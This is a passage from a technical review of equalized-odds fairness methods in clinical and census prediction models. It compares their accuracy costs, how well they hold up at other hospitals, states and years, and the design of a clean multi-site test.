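Four years later, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, got a much smaller loss with the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, though for different diagnoses. Their method, published in May, considers age, sex and race groups together. In each batch, it finds the group P whose positives have the lowest average predicted probability and the group N whose negatives have the highest. If s is the network's raw score for an image, the two penalty terms are

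M₊ = log(Σ exp(s) over all negatives) + log(Σ exp(−s) over P's positives),

M₋ = log(Σ exp(s) over N's negatives) + log(Σ exp(−s) over all positives),

and the objective is

ordinary loss + λ₊ × max(0, M₊) + λ₋ × max(0, M₋).

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so M₊ is roughly the highest score among negatives minus the lowest score among P's positives. If the negatives score −1 and 0 and the only positive in P scores 1, M₊ is −0.69 and there is no penalty. If that positive scores −0.5 instead, M₊ is 0.81.

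Although the method is named for equalized odds, neither of its terms compares error rates between groups. Both terms fall when the ranking improves for the group that currently looks worst. Making other groups' predictions worse generally doesn't reduce them, which removes much of the incentive to level down. The choice of group depends on base rates, since scores tend to be lower where a disease is rarer, so the chosen group, P, will often be the one with the fewest cases.

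Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 retinal scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions. They define the gap as one minus the average of (lowest TPR ÷ highest TPR) and (lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR). The table averages this gap over age, race and sex.

| | Gap, retinal scans | AUROC change | Gap, X-rays | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.354 | | 0.254 | |
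| FairBatch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversary | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| FaMI | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group terms | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

(GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, Just Train Twice to images that a first model misclassified. FaMI penalises information about the group in the network's features.)

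The new method left the smallest gap on both datasets and lost the least AUROC. Its lead over the next-best methods is uncertain because most of the gaps have standard errors between 0.03 and 0.06. The remaining gaps are also not trivial, since a value of 0.127 could mean that the lowest TPR is 95% of the highest and the lowest FPR only 80% of the highest. The results don't include each group's error rates, so it is unclear whether any group became worse off.

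### Why the studies disagree about the cost

Much of the disagreement comes from how far each method closed the gap. On X-rays, the large losses reported in 2022 came from nearly eliminating the gap, while the small loss reported in 2026 came from halving it, so both results could lie on similar trade-off curves. The policy studies closed their gap almost completely, but only in recall and at one cut-off. The hospital and X-ray studies used penalties meant to match whole score distributions.

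The size of the starting gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of 300,000 pupils drop out each year, and a list of 10,000 pupils with a precision of about 50% includes only 7% of those who drop out. If recall were 10% in one group and 4% in the other, the gap would look severe as a ratio of 2.5, but as a difference it would be six percentage points, smaller than many gaps on benchmark datasets.

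The measured cost depends just as much on the performance measure. If precision on that list fell by one percentage point, 100 fewer pupils at risk would receive help, but accuracy across all 300,000 pupils would fall by only 0.07 points. In the statin study, AUROC fell modestly while net benefit showed a clear drop, because AUROC does not measure whether a threshold still corresponds to the same risk.

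The measured loss in performance also depends on the baseline model. For statins, a light penalty looked useful until the unconstrained model's thresholds were corrected too. In the 2022 X-ray study, the baseline was trained on balanced data, while Kurian and colleagues used a baseline with ordinary training. Neither X-ray study tested separate thresholds for each group, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss comes from equalized odds itself and how much from enforcing it during training.

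## Tests at other hospitals, in other states and in later years

In theory, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds still satisfies it when only the base rates change. A new hospital or state usually differs in other ways too, so the only way to know whether the classifier still satisfies equalized odds there is to test it there. Few researchers have done this.

### Screening for COVID-19 at four hospital groups

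Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*. They trained a neural network to predict from blood tests and vital signs whether an emergency patient had COVID-19, while training an adversary to predict the patient's ethnicity from the network's score and the true diagnosis. The training data, from Oxford's hospitals, included 701 patients with COVID-19 from the first wave and, for each of them, 20 patients of similar age from before the pandemic, so prevalence was about 5%.

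Yang and colleagues then applied the fixed model to later patients in Oxford and to patients in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. They measured fairness by the standard deviations of the TPR and the FPR across ethnic groups.

| | Oxford, later patients | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,857 | 37,896 | 10,293 | 1,177 |
| Prevalence | 8.8% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
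| TPR spread, no adversary | 0.0387 | 0.0490 | 0.0985 | 0.0964 |
| TPR spread, adversary | 0.0224 | 0.0480 | 0.0975 | 0.0954 |
| FPR spread, no adversary | 0.0574 | 0.0361 | 0.0510 | 0.1039 |
| FPR spread, adversary | 0.0539 | 0.0361 | 0.0387 | 0.0970 |

The adversary reduced the TPR spread by 42% among Oxford's later patients but by only 1% or 2% at the other three sites. The FPR spread fell by about a quarter in Birmingham and by 7% in Bedfordshire, and didn't change in Portsmouth. AUROC fell slightly, by 0.010 in Portsmouth and 0.003 in Birmingham, with overlapping confidence intervals, and did not fall in Oxford or Bedfordshire.

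Differences in prevalence don't explain where the TPR gain disappeared. The gain was almost zero in Portsmouth and Birmingham, where prevalence was closest to the training data's 5%. It persisted in Oxford, where the hospitals were the same as in training but prevalence had risen to 8.8%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the adversary "demonstrably improved outcome fairness" without compromising performance. The Oxford figures support this, and the Birmingham FPRs do to some extent, but the TPRs outside Oxford don't. The fall of 0.001 at Portsmouth is barely larger than the rounding in the table. Every spread they report equals the square root of a number with four decimals, so they apparently rounded the variances first. The two Portsmouth values correspond to variances of 0.0024 and 0.0023, so the true difference between the spreads could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.002.

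The researchers give confidence intervals for AUROC, sensitivity and specificity but not for the spreads across ethnic groups, which are very uncertain because some groups are tiny. Birmingham had 439 patients with COVID-19. If prevalence was the same in every ethnic group there, about 21 of them were Black and 7 were of mixed ethnicity. Even if the model's true TPR were 0.85 in every group, chance alone would produce a spread in TPR of about 0.07 or 0.08, not far below the 0.098 they measured. In Bedfordshire, the two models' sensitivities of 84.7% and 85.4% correspond to 122 and 123 of the 144 patients with COVID-19, a net difference of one patient.

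Yang and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 0.9 on validation data and used it at every site. If only prevalence had differed between sites, the overall error rates would have been nearly the same. Sensitivity was similar everywhere, at 84% to 87%, but the FPR was about 18% in Bedfordshire and between 33% and 37% in Portsmouth. Differences in ethnic mix are far too small to explain this gap, so the model's input data for patients without COVID-19 must have differed between the two sites. The cohorts came from different phases of the pandemic, and Yang and colleagues also found signs that the data reflected each site's equipment and recording practices. They suggest setting thresholds separately for each site in future.

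### Larger rewards for smaller groups

In a second paper, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), Yang, Soltan and colleagues replaced the adversary with reinforcement learning, in which the model labels one patient at a time and learns from rewards and penalties. The reward for a correct label is inversely proportional to the size of the patient's ethnic group, so it is ten times as large for a patient from a group one-tenth the size. The penalty for a wrong label is inversely proportional to how common the patient's true diagnosis is. The rewards and penalties don't depend on differences in error rates between groups, so the method resembles reweighting more than an equalized-odds penalty.

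They again trained on Oxford patients and tested fixed models at the other three sites. This time they included patients from the second wave, which raised the training prevalence to 11.1%, and dropped patients whose ethnicity was unknown, mixed or "other".

| | TPR spread | FPR spread | Overall FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, ordinary network | 0.066 | 0.028 | 36.9% | 0.875 |
| Portsmouth, adversary | 0.050 | 0.014 | 40.5% | 0.865 |
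| Portsmouth, reinforcement learning | 0.047 | 0.037 | 48.8% | 0.834 |
| Birmingham, ordinary network | 0.069 | 0.052 | 33.3% | 0.868 |
| Birmingham, adversary | 0.072 | 0.039 | 36.3% | 0.865 |
| Birmingham, reinforcement learning | 0.057 | 0.041 | 42.6% | 0.849 |
| Bedfordshire, ordinary network | 0.059 | 0.039 | 19.7% | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, adversary | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 22.1% | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, reinforcement learning | 0.030 | 0.010 | 30.9% | 0.923 |

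Reinforcement learning narrowed five of the six spreads compared with the ordinary network, but it also wrongly flagged 9 to 12 more of every 100 patients without COVID-19. Its sensitivity was slightly lower in Portsmouth (87.6% against 89.0%) and higher in Bedfordshire (93.5% against 87.0%). The higher sensitivity in Bedfordshire may explain part of the narrower TPR spread there, since rates close to 100% leave less room for groups to differ.

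Reinforcement learning that ignores ethnicity is a better baseline for judging the effect of the reward itself. Compared with that baseline, the reward also narrowed five of the six spreads, and AUROC rose in Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The loss of performance therefore seems to come mostly from using reinforcement learning instead of ordinary training.

In Bedfordshire, the adversary's TPR spread was 0.0954 in the first paper and below 0.001 in the second. A spread below 0.001 requires almost identical TPRs in every group, but the reported sensitivities imply only 138 positives at this site, most of them probably white. In a group with eight positives, one more missed case would lower the TPR by 12.5 percentage points. Neither figure reliably estimates how the adversary would perform at a new hospital.

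Yang and colleagues also used the method to predict the discharge status of intensive-care patients in an American database. Compared with an ordinary network, the method barely changed the TPR spread (from 0.033 to 0.032) but reduced the FPR spread from 0.037 to 0.022. AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.829. The only test set came from the same database as the training data, so the experiment tests the method on another task but not at a new site.

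Both papers also describe models trained on pooled patients from all four hospital groups, with the hospital as the protected group. Adversarial training reduced the TPR spread between hospitals from 0.020 to 0.017, and reinforcement learning reduced it from 0.022 to 0.010. The training data included patients from every hospital, so these results are relevant to a developer who can collect data from the new site before training.

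### Predicting income in other states and years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the American census tasks that several benchmarks now use, including predicting whether a worker earns more than $50,000. Its main results concern equal acceptance rates, and separate experiments cover equal opportunity. The paper does not test full equalized odds.

Ding and colleagues varied the base rates while keeping the people and their features the same. They reconstructed the Adult dataset with each person's actual income, moved the income cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000, and retrained the models for each cut-off. At the usual $50,000, about 24% of everyone, 12% of Black people and 11% of women are positive. Near $25,000, which is close to the median income, achieving equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more than near $50,000. At high cut-offs, there were too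 few positives to compare methods reliably. Moving the cut-off also changes who counts as positive, so base rates may not fully explain the difference in lost accuracy.

Retraining in each state also gave varied results. When the goal was equal acceptance rates, adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. When the goal was equal opportunity, the effect of each method also varied by state, and in Maine none of the three methods tested visibly changed the result.

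Ding and colleagues then trained a model in one state and tested it, unchanged, in the other 49. Accuracy could rise or fall. The difference in acceptance rates between racial groups and the TPR gap could also move in either direction, even after they had adjusted the thresholds to remove the gap in the first state. In theory, a change in base rates alone should affect the difference in acceptance rates but not the TPR gap. The unstable TPR gap therefore suggests that something else changed too. For instance, the same occupation or level of education can go with a different income in another state. Some of the variation, however, will be sampling error in states with few people from one group. The tests covered only unconstrained and threshold-adjusted models, so they provide no evidence on in-processing.

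The tests over time did include in-processing. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014, with and without fairness methods, and applied them unchanged to each year up to 2018. One of the fairness methods was exponentiated gradient, the constrained training method described earlier. Accuracy declined slightly over the four years, but the gaps in TPR and acceptance rate stayed essentially constant.

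This is encouraging for a developer who plans to keep a model for a few years, but it is weaker evidence about changing base rates. Under prevalence shift, a constant difference in acceptance rates would mean that base rates had moved by about the same amount in each group, or hardly at all. Alternatively, workers' features may have stayed much the same while wage growth took more of them past $50,000. Acceptance rates would then stay constant and accuracy would fall, as it did. In either case, the experiment doesn't show what happens when one group's base rate rises much faster than another's.

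Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state, all with thresholds adjusted for equal acceptance rates. The separate models were 80.2% accurate, against 79.2% for the national model. Models without this fairness adjustment gained about as much from separate training, so the benefit came from fitting local data and had little to do with the adjustment.

### When several things change at once

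Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found a case in which a fairness correction made a model less fair in a new setting. They used records from a Boston hospital to predict whether an intensive-care patient would stay longer than three days. They trained the model on data from 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units. The new setting was the hospital's two cardiac units, with 10,442 patients.

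In one study, researchers adjusted a trained model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups, then kept the model and the correction fixed. In the general units, the correction reduced the gap, defined as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, to about 0.00001. In the cardiac units, it raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.16. The difference in accuracy between age groups was 7 points in both types of unit before the correction. It fell to 0.8 points in the general units and rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

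The size of the unadjusted model's gap had not differed significantly between the two settings, but the model did not favor the same age groups in both. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those it served less well in the general units and among those it served better in the cardiac units. A developer who looked only at the gap's size would not have seen this difference, which means that a correction for one setting can make the gap in the other worse. For example, if older patients' TPR is six points too low in one unit and four points too high in another, thresholds that raise it by six points would close the first gap and widen the second to about ten points.

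This was post-processing, and it is unclear whether in-processing would have done better. Training for equalized odds might have discouraged the network from using information that helped only in the general units, as Makar and D'Amour argue for X-rays. But it would also have fitted the network to those units' error patterns.

Schrouff and colleagues developed a test for what had changed. For each variable, the developer lists its likely causes, such as age and sex for a patient's earlier illnesses. A classifier estimates from those causes whether a record comes from the old or the new setting, and the developer uses these estimates to weight the records so that the causes have the same distribution in both. If the variable's weighted average still differs between the settings, the change of setting has affected it directly.

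Patients in the cardiac units were older and more often male. Even after weighting, their earlier illnesses and treatments differed, so equalized odds was not guaranteed to carry over. The tests found no direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that their tests may have lacked the power to detect one.

Their other example is a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 American cases without any fairness method. The share of cases in which the model's top three guesses included the right diagnosis differed by 1.05 percentage points between age groups in the American test data and by 12.86 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia. The mix of conditions, the images and the patients' ages all differed between the two countries' data. For seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia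 but not in the United States. Accuracy among patients who have a given condition is a kind of TPR, so a change in prevalence alone couldn't have caused this difference. However, the number of patients with any one condition was small.

Adding cases from Australian skin cancer clinics roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, but none of it came from Colombia, and a gap of 11.4 points between age groups remained there.

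### Retraining a depression model in four populations

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, worked with much larger differences in base rates. They trained new models in each of four populations, so their study can't show whether a model trained in one population keeps its gains in another.

| | People | Share with depression | TPR for women minus TPR for men |
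|---|---|---|---|
| American 18-year-olds, many at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 39.8% | 41 points |
| French university students | 4,184 | 12.6% | Not significant |
| American health survey | 36,259 | 8.7% | 17 points |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 3.9% | 11 points |

The sex gaps come from logistic regressions without any fairness method, and they followed the differences in base rates. Women had higher rates of depression in the three datasets with a significant gap, and there was no sex difference among the French students. Low-income Americans and foreign students in France also had higher rates of depression and higher TPRs. Unconstrained models tend to produce this pattern when base rates differ.

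Dang and colleagues tried three pre-processing and two post-processing methods, leaving out in-processing because it depends on the type of model. All the methods reduced the TPR gaps to some extent, and reweighing and one form of threshold adjustment usually did so with little loss of balanced accuracy. In the American survey, for example, reweighing cut the TPR gap between income groups from 25 points to 9. The clearest exception was the gap between the sexes among the 911 American teenagers, where every method substantially lowered balanced accuracy. That dataset had the highest base rate, but it was also the smallest, and sex was the model's most important feature.

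Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, the study's threshold method ranked first in 18 and reweighing in 12. The threshold method raises the true positive rate of disadvantaged groups but also produces more false positives in those groups, so it is better suited to equal opportunity than to equalized odds. In the study's measure of equalized odds, as in AIF360's, differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

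The four populations also differ in many other ways. The participants were teenagers, students or mostly over 40, and the models used between 23 and 143 features. Depression was defined by a single questionnaire answer in one dataset, a score on a nine-item questionnaire in another, a clinician's assessment in the third and a later diagnosis in the UK Biobank. The results show that some fairness methods remain useful after retraining in very different populations, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the base rate.

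### Multi-site studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested models at new sites more often than equalized-odds training. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) examines models that outline the heart in magnetic resonance images. At an external hospital, the uncorrected model had a smaller gap between racial groups than in the original data. Oversampling, which repeats training examples from the smaller group, lowered performance for both groups there and widened the gap. As in the cardiac-unit result, the correction became harmful where the original problem was smaller or different. However, the study measures the quality of outlines instead of error rates, and oversampling is a pre-processing method.

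*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) includes a fairness audit and validation on a second American health survey, but leaves fairness-aware training to future work. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* distinguishes gains on an internal test set from gains that persist at institutions with different patients, equipment or disease prevalence.

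### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start with a three-stage framework like the one in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use. Researchers first test the model on data from the original site, then apply it unchanged to data from a new site, and finally retrain it on the new data. Comparing the first two stages shows how well the model transfers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of retraining.

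For equalized odds, researchers would need to take three models through these stages: the unconstrained model, the same model with adjusted thresholds, and a model trained for equalized odds. The last two should have the same gap at the original site, since otherwise one might look more stable only because it began with a different gap. The share of the original gain that persists can then be calculated as

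(unconstrained gap − fair model's gap) at the new site ÷ the same difference at the original site.

In the first COVID-19 study, this share is about 6% at each of the other three sites if we measure the gap as the spread in true positive rates and use Oxford's later patients as the starting point. The share is negative for the correction in intensive care.

The researchers should also report each group's base rate, TPR and FPR at every site, so that readers can separate the effect of prevalence on accuracy from other effects. In the first COVID-19 study, sensitivity was about 85% at both Oxford and Bedfordshire, while specificity was about 70% at Oxford and 82% at Bedfordshire. These values give an accuracy of 71.3% at Oxford and 82.4% at Bedfordshire. Oxford's error rates with Bedfordshire's prevalence would give 71.8%, so prevalence accounts for only half a point of the 11-point difference.

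A difference in prevalence alone does not change the equalized-odds gap, so any change beyond sampling error must have another cause. Researchers can look for that cause by comparing score distributions between sites, separately for each combination of group and true label. They also need to confirm that both sites define the outcome the same way.

The test sites should include some where the groups' base rates are closer together than in the training data, some where they are further apart and, if possible, some where their order reverses, because the direction of the change affects which model is more accurate. Four hospitals with different overall prevalence are not enough for this if nobody reports the prevalence in each ethnic group.

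Such a test also needs many positives. If two groups both have a true TPR of 0.85, estimating the difference between their TPRs to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 390 positives in each group. At a prevalence of 5%, that is nearly 8,000 patients per group. Bedfordshire had 71 South Asian patients and 36 Black patients in total. Comparing two models on the same patients needs fewer patients, because both models give most of them the same label, but a study would still have to combine small ethnic groups or collect data from many hospitals.

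The main analysis should keep the original thresholds, because resetting them can by itself bring back the difference in error rates between groups. A second analysis should have each site reset its thresholds.
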